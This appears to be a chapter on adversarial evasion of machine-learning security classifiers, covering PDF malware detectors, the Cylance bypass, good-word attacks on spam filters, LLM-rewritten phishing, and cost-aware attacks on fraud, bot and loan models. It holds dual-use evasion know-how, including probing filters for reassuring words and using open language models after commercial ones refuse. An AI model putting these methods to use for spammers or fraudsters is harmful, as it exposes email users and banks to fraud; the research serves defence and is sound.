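To harden a detector, the researchers attacked it, added the successful evasions to its training data, retrained it and repeated the process. They used EvadeML for the attacks in one version and a simulated attacker that changed feature values directly in another. In a third version, the simulated attacker could not change the conserved features.

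| Detector | Original | Hardened on feature values | Same, conserved features fixed | Hardened with EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numbers | 2% | 100% | Not tested | 96% |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Before hardening, all the detectors had an AUC of about 0.999 on ordinary files. A designer looking only at that score would have had no reason to prefer the version of PDFRate that stopped every attack over the one that stopped 2% of them.

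Training against simulated changes to feature values was enough to harden PDFRate but left the structural detectors open to many attacks. Holding the conserved features constant in those simulations closed most of the gap, probably because the detectors were no longer trained on malware that couldn't exist.

To find the conserved features, the researchers deleted one object at a time from each malicious file and checked whether the file still behaved maliciously. If it didn't, they replaced the object with one from a harmless file instead. A feature counted as conserved for that file if both changes stopped the malicious behaviour. They then combined the results across files, which left eight conserved features out of 6,087 for SL2013.

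Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to select the eight most useful features for a linear classifier, but only three were conserved. The method had to select 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones. It can miss a conserved feature that is also common in harmless files, as pages are in PDFs. Other features, such as whether a file names an author, predict malware well only because attackers are lazy, and attackers can easily change them.

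A classifier that used only the eight conserved features resisted every EvadeML attack, but it wasn't practical because it missed 11% of malicious files at a threshold that flagged 4% of harmless ones. Another attack, which hides malicious code in harmless files, evaded the classifier with a sizeable share of files because the code was in places the classifier didn't check. So even a feature that malware needs in order to work protects a classifier only if the classifier can recognise it in every form.

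Robustness to one attack also poorly predicted robustness to another. SL2013 and Hidost were nearly immune to EvadeML after being hardened with it, but in most tests their robustness fell to 0% against MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add. The versions hardened against a simulated attack that left conserved features unchanged stopped every MalGAN attack. Hardening against this broad simulated attack seems to have made the detectors robust to a wider range of attacks than hardening with EvadeML did.

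### One trick for most malware

In July 2019, researchers at Skylight, an Australian security firm, announced a trick that got most malware past the antivirus product of Cylance, a company owned by BlackBerry. According to the CERT Coordination Center's public security advisory, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the product used a neural network to classify programs and was designed to let trusted software through. It relied too heavily on certain pieces of text as signs that a program was harmless. An attacker could append this text to a malicious file without rewriting the malware.

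Skylight's trick worked on more than 83% of the 384 malicious files it tested, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus*. Many files went from a score of −900, meaning clearly malicious, to 900, meaning harmless. The advisory puts the reported success rate at about 85% and says Cylance's own tests found 50%. It concludes that the attack would take little effort at either rate, and that even unskilled attackers could use it.

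Cylance first said it was investigating whether the bypass was real or caused by a misconfigured product. Three days after the announcement, it sent customers an automatic patch. The company said it had added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features easiest to tamper with. It described the flaw as fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the specific text that Skylight had used, but thought the remaining features would "almost certainly" allow similar attacks.

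Skylight's researchers needed skill to reverse engineer the product and find the trick, but using it took almost none. Counting all their work as part of the effort needed for one evasion would have made the product look much safer than it was. The designers might have caught the problem with an insertion test, by taking text from the software they wanted to trust and adding it to known malware.

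### Classifiers that added content can't reassure

A designer can rule out this kind of attack with a monotonic classifier, in which adding a feature can raise the suspicion score f but never lower it. If x′ contains every feature in x, then f(x) ≤ f(x′). When the score is a weighted sum of features, this means having no negative weights.

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) trained and tested a monotonic classifier on over a million programs. In a test that respected the order in which the programs appeared, it detected 62% of malware while flagging 1% of harmless programs. This was about 13% less than an ordinary classifier with unrestricted features detected. Microsoft has since described using monotonic models in its malware detection, and notes that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to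 evade them.

A monotonic filter loses accuracy because it can't treat any feature as reassuring. Suppose two messages contain the same sales pitch, but one comes from a customer's regular supplier and refers to an existing order. The filter can't count that reference in the message's favor, because a spammer could add one too. If spam differs from some legitimate mail only in lacking reassuring features, a monotonic filter can't block the spam without also blocking that mail.

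Researchers have tried weaker rules with smaller drawbacks. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) requires only that insertions can't make a malicious file look harmless, and sets no such rule for harmless files. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) accounts for the cost of faking features by limiting how far all the cheaply faked ones together can lower a score. Those features can then change the result in borderline cases, but not when the classifier would otherwise confidently reject the input. A spam filter built this way could still lower an email's spam score slightly for containing business words.

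The 13% loss may not be inevitable either. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that if an accurate classifier resists such attacks, there is a way to process the features that gives an equally accurate monotonic classifier. The difficulty is finding the right way to process them.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) proposes one approach, called MalSets. An ordinary neural network on yes-or-no features first turns each feature into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. If a malicious feature has the numbers (5, 0) and an added harmless one has (−4, 1), the sum is (1, 1), so the harmless feature has cancelled most of the evidence. MalSets instead takes the largest number in each position, which gives (5, 1), and then computes a weighted sum of these numbers with no negative weights. Adding a feature can never lower the largest number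 in a position, so it can never lower the score.

The researchers trained MalSets on Android apps from 2021, updated it every month, and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Five kinds of attacker could each add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. None got malware past MalSets, but this was already mathematically guaranteed, so it is less useful than the finding that MalSets also matched the best detectors when nobody was attacking. This may be partly because MalSets can use features that were not in its training data. Of the distinct features in the test period, 85% had not occurred in the training year, and the usual detectors ignore such features.

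For attacks that only add content, an engineer can establish robustness from the classifier's structure, without predicting anything. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that remove or disguise features, which Herzog and colleagues left out. This would be a serious gap in a spam filter, since spammers can easily misspell or reword a sales pitch.

### Searching for the cheapest evasion

When no such guarantee applies, the engineer can search directly for the change that gets an input through with the least effort. In 2005, Lowd and Meek studied this problem from the attacker's side, asking how many messages an attacker must submit to a filter to find an evasion that takes close to the least possible effort. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can see whether each submission gets through.

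An attacker needs few test submissions to find the cheapest attack on a classifier that uses a weighted sum. If each further unit of a feature costs as much as the one before, the cheapest attack changes only the feature with the most weight per dollar, because a dollar spent on any other feature changes the score less. The attacker can find that feature by testing how much of each one it takes to get a message through. When costs rise with each further unit, as they did in the Kenyan study, changing several features at once is cheaper. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends the results to a wider family of classifiers, including some with curved boundaries. The number of submissions needed grows only moderately with the number of features, and the attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the boundary.

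A defender has an easier task because they can look inside the model, but the computation required still varies greatly between models. Herzog and colleagues estimate that choosing the best piece of code to add takes about a billion operations per step for an ordinary network of the kind they tested, but about a million for MalSets.

Searching for attacks addresses the engineer's question more directly than measuring evenness or attribution. If the search finds a working message that gets through for two dollars, an attacker can evade the filter for two dollars or less. A failed search is weaker evidence because another attack may succeed, as MalGAN did against detectors hardened with EvadeML. The result also depends on the cost function, and assigning every changed word the same cost would repeat the mistake made in measuring evenness.

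Zhang and colleagues wrote that they knew of no way to estimate a classifier's resistance to evasion without simulating attacks. They therefore built simulated attacks into the choice of features, looking for the set that maximises

G + λS,

where G is accuracy on ordinary data, S is the hardness of evasion, and λ sets how much accuracy the engineer will give up for security. Attribution can still save time by suggesting which features the search should try first, as it did for Amich and Eshete's attacker.

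## Spam: words that make a message look legitimate

In the early 2000s, the most popular kind of spam filter was naive Bayes, which counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Anyone with a copy of such a filter can see what it relies on by reading the weight of each word, without probes or attribution. An attack's success depends on how hard it is to find and add the right words, and on whether the altered message still persuades anyone.

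*An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* (2000) points out that a message is spam because someone mass-mailed it blindly, whatever it contains. By this definition, even a sales pitch for pills is only indirect evidence of spam, since the recipient might have asked for a price list. Filtering by words worked anyway because spam had a recognisable style and often covered topics that were rare in other mail.

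### How the filter adds up evidence

A naive Bayes filter computes the log-odds that a message is spam:

log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(wᵢ | spam) / P(wᵢ | legitimate)].

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. The sum adds a term for each word wᵢ in the message, and this term is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. Some versions also make small adjustments for absent words. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

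Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero, and the filter has learned these figures.

| Word | Share of spam with it | Share of legitimate mail with it | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pills" | 4% | 0.1% | 3.69 |
| "cheap" | 6% | 2% | 1.10 |
| "invoice" | 1% | 5% | −1.61 |
| "agenda" | 0.5% | 4% | −2.08 |

The filter blocks any message with at least a 90% probability of being spam, which corresponds to a score of at least 2.20. The message "cheap pills" scores 3.69 + 1.10 = 4.79, a probability of 99%. If the spammer adds "invoice", the score falls to 3.18, or 96%, and the filter still blocks the message. Adding "agenda" as well lowers the score to 1.10, or 75%, so the filter lets the message through even though it still contains "cheap pills".

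The filter treats words as independent of each other within each kind of mail, which is why the method is called "naive". The word "agenda" therefore counts as much in an advertisement for pills as it does in a message from a colleague, even though a person would find it odd in the advertisement.

### How many words does it take?

Early opinions on whether this worked in practice tended to follow commercial interests. Graham-Cumming (2006) notes in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that companies selling other kinds of filter said it did, while those behind Bayesian filters said it didn't. Paul Graham, a programmer who helped make Bayesian filters popular, argued in 2002 that the most innocent words are the names of the recipient's friends and the terms the recipient uses at work. These differ for each recipient, so a spammer can't know them.

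Graham-Cumming's own experiments partly supported this. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the copies were delivered. But when he sent one user 10,000 messages with a hidden image that let the sender detect delivery, he found a small set of words that got the spam through. Email programs can block this feedback by not loading remote images.

Graham's argument applies to a filter trained on one person's mail. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested filters shared by many people. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which is a form of logistic regression, on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, and tested both on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May 2004. They set the thresholds so each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that partly reflects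 users' labelling mistakes. The filters were easier to attack when they blocked only 5% of legitimate mail.

The researchers first tried attacks that need no access to the filter. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers had already been using them. Common English words worked, but getting half of the blocked spam through took roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked best, and a spammer can find them by comparing public collections of text.

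A spammer with an account behind the filter can do better by sending test messages. The spammer first changes an accepted message one word at a time until the filter blocks it, which gives a message that is only just blocked. The next step is to add each dictionary word to a separate copy of that message. If a word gets its copy through, the filter must count that word as a sign of legitimate mail. With more test messages, the spammer can then find which of these words have the largest weights.

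The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through, with the average number of test messages in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, without access | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The first row is optimistic for the spammer because the text collection that supplied the best words for one filter supplied the worst for the other.

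On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, so an engineer comparing error rates would have chosen it. But its most negative weight was nearly five times as large as that of naive Bayes, which was a warning sign. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. Logistic regression, the same kind of model, isn't always the weaker choice. Of the eight linear filters that Biggio and colleagues attacked, a logistic regression with the largest vocabulary, 20,000 words, held up best.

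The number of test messages worth sending to find the words depends on how many emails the spammer can then use them in. Lowd and Meek suggest that 100,000 test messages would be reasonable for someone who wants to get 10 million emails past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

### Retraining, and planning ahead

Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They simulated a spammer who added up to 100 words from a list of 1,000 good ones, stopping as soon as the message got through. With the list that was quicker to find, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% less spam than before and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. After retraining on 5,000 messages that included such attacks, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had without an attack. This shows that a filter can learn to ignore a particular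 list, but a spammer could then look for a new one. Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" that retraining is faster than finding a new list.

Retraining gives spammers another way to interfere. Graham-Cumming sent 341,700 messages, each containing a single made-up word, to a filter that automatically learned from its own decisions. The messages diluted the filter's statistics about real spam words, and its detection rate fell from 99.8% to just under 97%, which let through only about 100 more spam emails.

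Dalvi and colleagues tried to prepare the filter before the attack. Their filter knows what each change costs the spammer, so for any message x′ it can work out which spam messages a spammer would have turned into x′. It adds up their probabilities:

P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would send as x′.

In the example, few spammers would naturally mention cheap pills, an invoice and an agenda in the same message. But "cheap pills" is common in spam, and adding "invoice" and "agenda" may be the easiest way to get such a message past the filter. The filter therefore treats the combination as likely spam, even though the two added words still suggest legitimate mail in other messages.

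The test used 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could add at most 20 words, add words totalling at most 200 characters, or replace at most 20 words with synonyms.

| Spammer's changes | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by prepared filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | |
| Adding words, fixed cost per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, cost by length | 477 | 94 |
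| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The prepared filter completely undid the effect of added words without blocking any more legitimate mail. Synonyms were harder to counter, perhaps because they remove evidence that added words leave in place.

These results are close to a best case, because the filter knew the spammer's costs exactly and the spammer planned the attack against the old filter without expecting a new one. Lowd and Meek call these assumptions unrealistic. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, neither settled on a fixed strategy. Once spammers used a good word heavily, it became a sign of spam, so they dropped it, and it then became a sign of legitimate mail again. Björkegren and colleagues' retrained rules alternated in much the same way.

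### Disguising the words that suggest spam

Spammers can misspell incriminating words, as in the "V1agra" of Computerworld's *Uh-oh*, or disguise them less visibly with letters from another alphabet. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a", but a computer stores it as a different character, so a word containing it doesn't match anything the filter has learned. When Sokolov, Olufowobi and Herndon (2020) replaced seven letters this way in *Visual spoofing in content-based spam detection*, the accuracy of four common kinds of classifier on Enron emails fell from nearly 100% to about 50%.

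Most of these errors were legitimate messages that the classifiers labelled as spam, so they don't show that the attack helps spammers. The researchers replaced the letters in all the test mail, but a real spammer can change only their own messages. Replacing the letters hides the words that suggest a message is legitimate as well as those that suggest it is spam, and these classifiers apparently treated a message with neither as spam. The only evidence that the trick helps spammers is one scam email, which a live spam filter caught in its original form and delivered after the letters were changed.

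Defenders can undo this trick fairly easily. Training on text with the replaced letters brought accuracy back to nearly 100%, and Sokolov and colleagues also suggest converting the letters back before classifying a message. Legitimate English messages rarely contain Cyrillic letters inside words, so these letters could become a sign of spam. A correctly spelled "agenda" is harder to counter because it looks the same in spam and in legitimate mail.

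### From words to senders and links

Words are easy to change, so filters also use the sender's reputation, the links in the text, and the headers, which record details such as the servers that handled the message.

*Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (Josten and Weis, 2024) shows how much headers can matter. Josten and Weis ran about 2,000 old spam messages through SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, with its default settings. The filter missed 38% of the messages when they kept most of their original headers and 91% when they kept only basic ones such as the date and subject.

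Spammers can forge some headers, including the sender's address, to exploit a bank's good reputation. Authentication makes this harder. The owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, or adds a digital signature that the recipient's provider can check. A spammer can also register a domain for a few dollars and authenticate its mail correctly, so passing these checks isn't evidence of honesty. But a new domain has no reputation, so the spammer has to build one over time or break into an account that already has one.

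Links are partly a conserved feature. A phishing email, which tries to trick someone into giving away a password, usually needs a link to a fake login page. But the attacker can change where the link points, such as by buying another domain when filters block the first. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, assume that a realistic attacker uses lookalike domains or compromised accounts, and reuses each domain for many victims to avoid registering too many. Reuse saves money, but it also lets filters recognise the domain.

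### Fluent spam

Lowd and Meek suggested in 2005 that a spammer could disguise a list of good words by having a language model write sentences around them. Spammers can now use much better models to rewrite the whole message, which matters for filters that treat clumsy wording as a sign of spam.

A 2025 study by researchers at Columbia, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda estimated that AI writes over half of spam, according to Columbia Engineering. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors, and that attackers seemed to be testing which wordings got past filters. The study's lead author, Hao, says that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails, which makes spam harder to detect. The study analysed malicious emails that Barracuda had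 detected, so it can't show how many others got through.

Clumsy wording hasn't disappeared from phishing either. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), language models judged 51% of real targeted phishing emails to be naturally written, compared with 100% of the phishing emails that GPT and Claude wrote. The real emails came from an industry archive, and some may be several years old.

To test the effect on a filter, Josten and Weis had GPT-3.5 reword the bodies of spam messages that SpamAssassin had caught, leaving the headers and links unchanged. Of the 137 reworded messages with basic headers, 74% got through, compared with 9% of the 1,135 that had most of their original headers. Rewording was therefore very effective when the filter had little besides words to analyze, but otherwise the headers were usually enough for it to catch the message. Simply replacing suspicious words with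 milder ones got less than 1% through in either case.

Rewording cost 0.17 cents per message, and a spammer can send each version to thousands of people. GPT-3.5 refused about a fifth of the requests and the newer GPT-4o refused nearly 95%, but an attacker can use an open model instead, as Czybik and colleagues did. The spam was almost 20 years old, so the results may not apply to current spam or to a carefully configured filter.

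Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) included commercial filters in their tests in *Next-Generation Phishing*. They had a language model rewrite 600 phishing emails, first with instructions alone and then with three examples of successful rewriting. The sender's details stayed the same. Each filter missed the following number of emails:

| Filter | Original | Rewritten | Rewritten with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
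| Gmail | 11 | 41 | 117 |
| Proofpoint | 8 | 46 | 95 |
| SpamAssassin | 24 | 55 | 135 |
| Naive Bayes | 33 | 82 | 182 |

Gmail's miss rate rose from about 2% to almost 20%, so the wording clearly affected its filtering, but it still caught four fifths of the rewritten emails. The researchers sent the emails to test accounts, and a real campaign might be easier to spot because of its volume or its sender's history. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) repeats the claim that Google's filters stop 99.9% of spam. That rate covers all spam, so it could stay high even if the filters missed well-written messages much more often, as long as those messages were rare.

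Filters can adapt to rewritten messages much as they adapted to good words. When Afane and colleagues added machine-written phishing to the training data, the accuracy of three simple classifiers on rewritten emails rose by 10% to 13%. Some filters may not need these extra examples. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes a neural network trained only on older phishing and harmless mail. It had an F1 score, which combines how much phishing a filter catches with how often its warnings are right, of 91% on 333 machine-written phishing emails. A filter can learn to recognise a request for a password even when the email is written in fluent English.

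### Getting past the filter and persuading the reader

Rewording a spam message is less likely to spoil its sales pitch than adding 100 words, because the result can read like an ordinary email. Josten and Weis found that their reworded messages stayed close in meaning to the originals, with an average similarity of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, but they didn't show the messages to readers.

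Czybik and colleagues sent phishing emails to about 7,700 university staff as part of a security training programme. A general email written by a language model had a click rate of 3.7%, compared with 4.1% for one written by people. The two emails covered different topics, so the difference may not reflect writing quality, but the result gives no sign that machine-written text is more persuasive by itself. When a model used public information to personalise each email, at a cost of about 3 cents, around 10% of recipients clicked. When a researcher personalised the emails by hand, 24% clicked, though these emails went to only 100 people.

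The university's spam filter was set to let all these emails through, so the 10% is the success rate among people who receive the message. An attacker would reach fewer people. Multiplying the 10% by the share of rewritten emails that got past Gmail would be misleading, because the emails were different and a filter might respond to personal details, which Afane and colleagues didn't test. To measure exploitability, researchers would have to send the same messages through a working filter and count both deliveries and responses.

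Using a language model as the filter doesn't remove the need for information about the sender. Afane and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 400 messages. Each model missed between 3 and 16 of the originals, and between 46 and 124 of the versions rewritten with examples. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that they were good at detecting phishing, but their results depended on whether they saw a message's metadata, such as its sender. They also had trouble telling spam from valid mail. The same advertisement can be spam or valid depending on whether the recipient signed up for it, and the wording often doesn't show whether they did.

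## Fraud and fake accounts: features with a price

Spammers can change words almost for free, but some features that fraud detectors use have a market price. A fraudster who wants to pay with a different type of card has to buy another stolen card, and someone who wants a fake social media account to look popular can buy likes for it. Researchers can use these prices to estimate whether an attack would make money as well as whether it would work.

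Fraud detectors mostly use tabular data, in which each row is a payment and each column is a feature, such as the amount or the type of device.

### Why distance is the wrong measure

Studies of attacks on image classifiers usually allow the attacker to make only small changes to an image, so that people won't notice them. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that this limit makes little sense for payments. It is not obvious whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a small change. Fraudsters also have no reason to prefer small changes. If a detector would pass a fraudulent payment of $2,000 as readily as one of $200, they will choose $2,000.

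A distance limit also treats every successful attack as equally valuable, although the $2,000 payment brings in ten times as much. Kireev and colleagues therefore define an attacker's profit, which they call utility, as gain minus cost:

u = g(x) − c(x, x′).

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, c is what the attacker pays for the changes, and g is what the attacker earns if the attack succeeds.

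A cost-bounded attacker has the same budget for every attempt and makes any change that works within it. A utility-bounded attacker goes ahead only if the profit is at least τ, so the budget for each attempt is g(x) − τ, where g(x) is the payment if the attack succeeds. If τ is $50, this attacker will spend up to $10 to get a $60 payment and up to $1,950 to get a $2,000 payment.

The defender doesn't need to know the exact prices. A detector that withstands an attacker who pays certain prices will also withstand one who has to pay higher prices for the same changes, so low estimates are safe. But with low estimates, the defender may give up accuracy to stop attacks that nobody would find worthwhile.

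### The most change per dollar

Kireev and colleagues use a greedy search to find attacks. It tries every permitted change to a single feature, divides the resulting rise in the model's score by the change's price, and makes the change with the highest ratio. It repeats this with the altered input until the model's decision changes or the budget runs out.

Suppose a detector passes payments that it considers at least 50% likely to be legitimate, and it gives one fraudulent payment 30%.

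| Change | Price | Rise in probability | Points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device type | $0.10 | 8 points | 80 |
| Email domain | $0.20 | 10 points | 50 |
| Card type | $20 | 25 points | 1.25 |

If the rises add up, the search changes the device first, then the email domain, and reaches 48%. It then has to change the card as well, for a total of $20.30. Changing only the card would have reached 55% for $20, 30 cents less. Either way, the attack loses money on a $15 payment.

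The researchers compared the greedy search with a slower one that always finds the cheapest attack. In the median case, the attack found by the greedy search cost no more than the cheapest one. On average it cost 1.8 times as much, and in a few cases over 100 times as much. So an engineer who uses a greedy search may sometimes conclude that an attack is too expensive when a cheap one exists.

### Three datasets and their prices

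Kireev and colleagues tested the search on three public datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Changeable features and assumed prices | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEECIS, about 600,000 payments | Detect fraud | Device type, $0.10; email domain, $0.20; card type, $20 | Payment amount |
| TwitterBot, over 3,400 accounts | Detect bots | Likes or retweets per tweet, $0.025; tweets or replies, $2 | Number of followers |
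| HomeCredit, about 300,000 loan applicants | Predict default | 28 of 33 features, from $0.10 for the hour of the application to $1,000 for education, and more for credit scores | Loan amount |

The researchers took some prices, such as those of cards and SIM cards, from darknet markets and guessed others. Unlike the costs in the Kenyan experiment, none of these prices are based on observing people try to change the features.

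The price of a better credit score shows how costs can rise. The researchers assumed that an applicant can pay $10,000 to share the credit of someone with a perfect score of 1, and that this closes half the gap between the applicant's score and 1. Raising a score from x to x′ then costs

$10,000 × log₂[(1 − x)/(1 − x′)].

The first $10,000 takes a score from 0.5 to 0.75, and the next takes it only to 0.875.

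They attacked logistic regression, boosted decision trees and TabNet, a neural network designed for tabular data. The success rates below are averages over the three models and include only cases that the model classified correctly before the attack. In the last column, the attacker had to at least break even.

| | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Must break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 45% ($10) | 57% ($30) | 56% |
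| Twitter bots | 80% ($1,000) | 85% ($10,000) | 22% |

### What 30 cents buys

The $10 budget overstates the cost of card fraud. A new card type cost $20, so the successful attacks on this budget can only have changed the device type and the email domain, which together cost 30 cents. Letting attackers change the card as well raised the success rate by only about 11 points.

Changing all three features costs $20.30, so an attacker with more than $30 shouldn't do any better than one with $30. But Kireev and colleagues report a 68% success rate for the greedy search with no budget limit. Searches that kept 10 or 100 candidates at each step stayed at about 56% without a limit, so 57% is probably closer to the true maximum.

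Requiring attackers to break even made almost no difference for card fraud, presumably because most payments were worth far more than the changes cost. That result is an average across models, which differed widely. Nearly all attacks on TabNet succeeded, with an average profit of $125 at one budget, while the success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower. But logistic regression was only 62% accurate, where guessing would give 50%, and an attacker has little to exploit in a model that learns little from its features.

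### Features that accuracy doesn't need

A simple defence is to ignore every feature that an attacker can change. The researchers masked those features, replacing them with zeros in both training and testing, and compared the accuracy.

| | All features | Changeable features masked | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Card fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

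In Twitter bot detection, an attacker who changed likes and retweets evaded the unmasked models about 80% of the time. Masking these features lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, a negligible difference with so few accounts. An engineer who ranked features by how much accuracy falls without them would therefore put likes and retweets near the bottom.

This can happen because a model trained without a feature can learn to use others that carry the same information. Masking with retraining therefore measures whether a model could do without the feature, not how much the existing model relies on it. If the number of likes and another property both help identify human accounts, a model trained on both may use both, and changing the likes can still change its decision.

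Masking is clearly the right defence against Twitter bots if the list of changeable features is complete, but it may not be. Kireev and colleagues mention that attackers can buy accounts of a different age, but their price list doesn't include account age. If the masked models use account age, an attacker could evade them by buying an older account.

The decision to mask is harder for the other two datasets. Masking lowered accuracy by 7 points for card fraud and eliminated more than two thirds of the loan models' advantage over guessing. A bank would have to weigh the fraud it prevents by masking against the extra mistakes the model makes when nobody is attacking.

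### When a follower counts as a dollar

The Twitter bot models look much safer when attacks have to pay for themselves, since the attack success rate falls from 80% to 22%. But the researchers subtracted costs in dollars from gains in followers, which treats each follower as worth $1. A bot with 300 followers therefore counted as worth $300. If a follower is worth ten cents, the attacker can spend only $30 on that bot before losing money, and fewer attacks will break even.

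The price of likes is also questionable. The feature is the average number of likes per tweet, but 2.5 cents looks like the price of a single like. To raise the average by one on an account with 400 tweets, an attacker would have to buy 400 likes, which would cost $10 at that price. If the model used 2.5 cents as the cost of that increase, it greatly underestimated the cost of the attack.

The 22% is therefore only a rough illustration, but it shows how strongly a model's apparent safety depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who sells fake accounts won't spend $1,000 on one worth $300, but a group trying to influence an election might, because it isn't trying to earn the money back.

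### Protecting the cases worth attacking

Kireev and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the model learns from simulated attacks. Training against a cost-bounded attacker protects every case against the same amount of spending, while training against a utility-bounded attacker gives more protection to cases where the attacker stands to gain more.

This mattered most for loans, where a successful attack on an undefended model brought an average profit of $400,000 to $600,000. Cost-bounded training did little to stop profit-seeking attackers, and at one setting their profit rose. A fixed budget is a poor estimate of what attackers will spend when a large loan can justify spending thousands of dollars. Utility-bounded training reduced the attack success rate by 40% without lowering accuracy, even when it targeted only attacks that would make at least $1 million.

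On card fraud, cost-bounded training helped against both kinds of attacker. With a training budget of $30, however, it reduced accuracy so much that masking was the better choice. This makes sense, because $30 is enough to change every feature on the list.

The defences depend on reasonably good estimates of the attacker's costs and gains. Attackers with much larger budgets could still make large profits against a model trained to resist those with small budgets. Kireev and colleagues recommend utility-bounded training when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants, because it worked better against profit-seeking attackers and about as well against those with a fixed budget.

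### Payments that could exist

An altered payment or loan application also has to be valid, or the bank's software will reject it before it reaches the detector. Tables often store a category as several numbers, with 1 for the actual value and 0 for the others. An attack that slightly changes these numbers can produce an invalid record, such as a card that is nine tenths Visa and one tenth Mastercard. A loan's monthly instalment must also match its amount, interest rate and term.

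In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked small neural networks trained on the same card fraud data and on Lending Club loans. They counted the predictions that changed while the record remained valid and averaged the counts over three runs.

| Attack | Card fraud | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rules; invalid records discarded afterwards | 0 | 3.7 |
| Repairs the record after each step | 93.7 | 2,071 |
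| Repairs the record and changes only fields that attackers control | 4.3 | 2,832.3 |

An engineer who used only the first method would have wrongly thought both networks were safe, because the attack was bad at producing valid records.

Limiting the attacker to fields they control nearly eliminated successful attacks on the card-fraud network, which suggests that it relied mostly on fields that fraudsters can't alter. On the loan network, the attack changed about 2,830 predictions with or without this limit. More of those attacks were valid with the limit, because without it, over a quarter of the applications whose prediction changed broke a rule. The loan network apparently relied on fields that borrowers fill in themselves, such as income and the purpose of the loan.

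The 4.3 seems hard to reconcile with the 45% and 57% success rates that Kireev and colleagues found on the same card fraud data. A likely reason is that Zeng and colleagues limited the attack by distance. The attack could change each number by at most 0.1, too little to turn a 0 into a 1, so the repair step would always restore the original category. The attacker couldn't switch device type or email domain, although Kireev and colleagues price these changes at 30 cents together. Zeng and colleagues describe their limit as a stress test and say that future work should use monetary costs.

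### Silence as a sign of a real voice

Some fraudsters imitate a person's voice. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) mentions a case in which a synthetic voice helped criminals trick a chief executive out of $243,000. Companies that identify callers by voice therefore need to detect synthetic speech. Many researchers have trained detectors for this on the ASVspoof 2019 dataset.

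Müller and colleagues noticed that the genuine recordings in this dataset tend to have longer silences at the beginning and end. Developers of speech synthesisers usually trim silence from their training recordings, so the synthetic speech starts almost immediately.

To test how much this reveals, the researchers trained a small network on only the length of the silence at the start. Its equal error rate was 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is the error rate at the threshold where a detector rejects the same share of genuine recordings as it accepts of fakes.

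A removal test showed that an LSTM network trained on complete recordings also relied on the silence. Its error rate rose from 7.4% to 35.3% when the researchers trimmed the silence from the test recordings. RawNet2, an official baseline for the 2021 ASVspoof competition, had an error rate of 3.6% when trained with the silence and 15.5% when trained without it.

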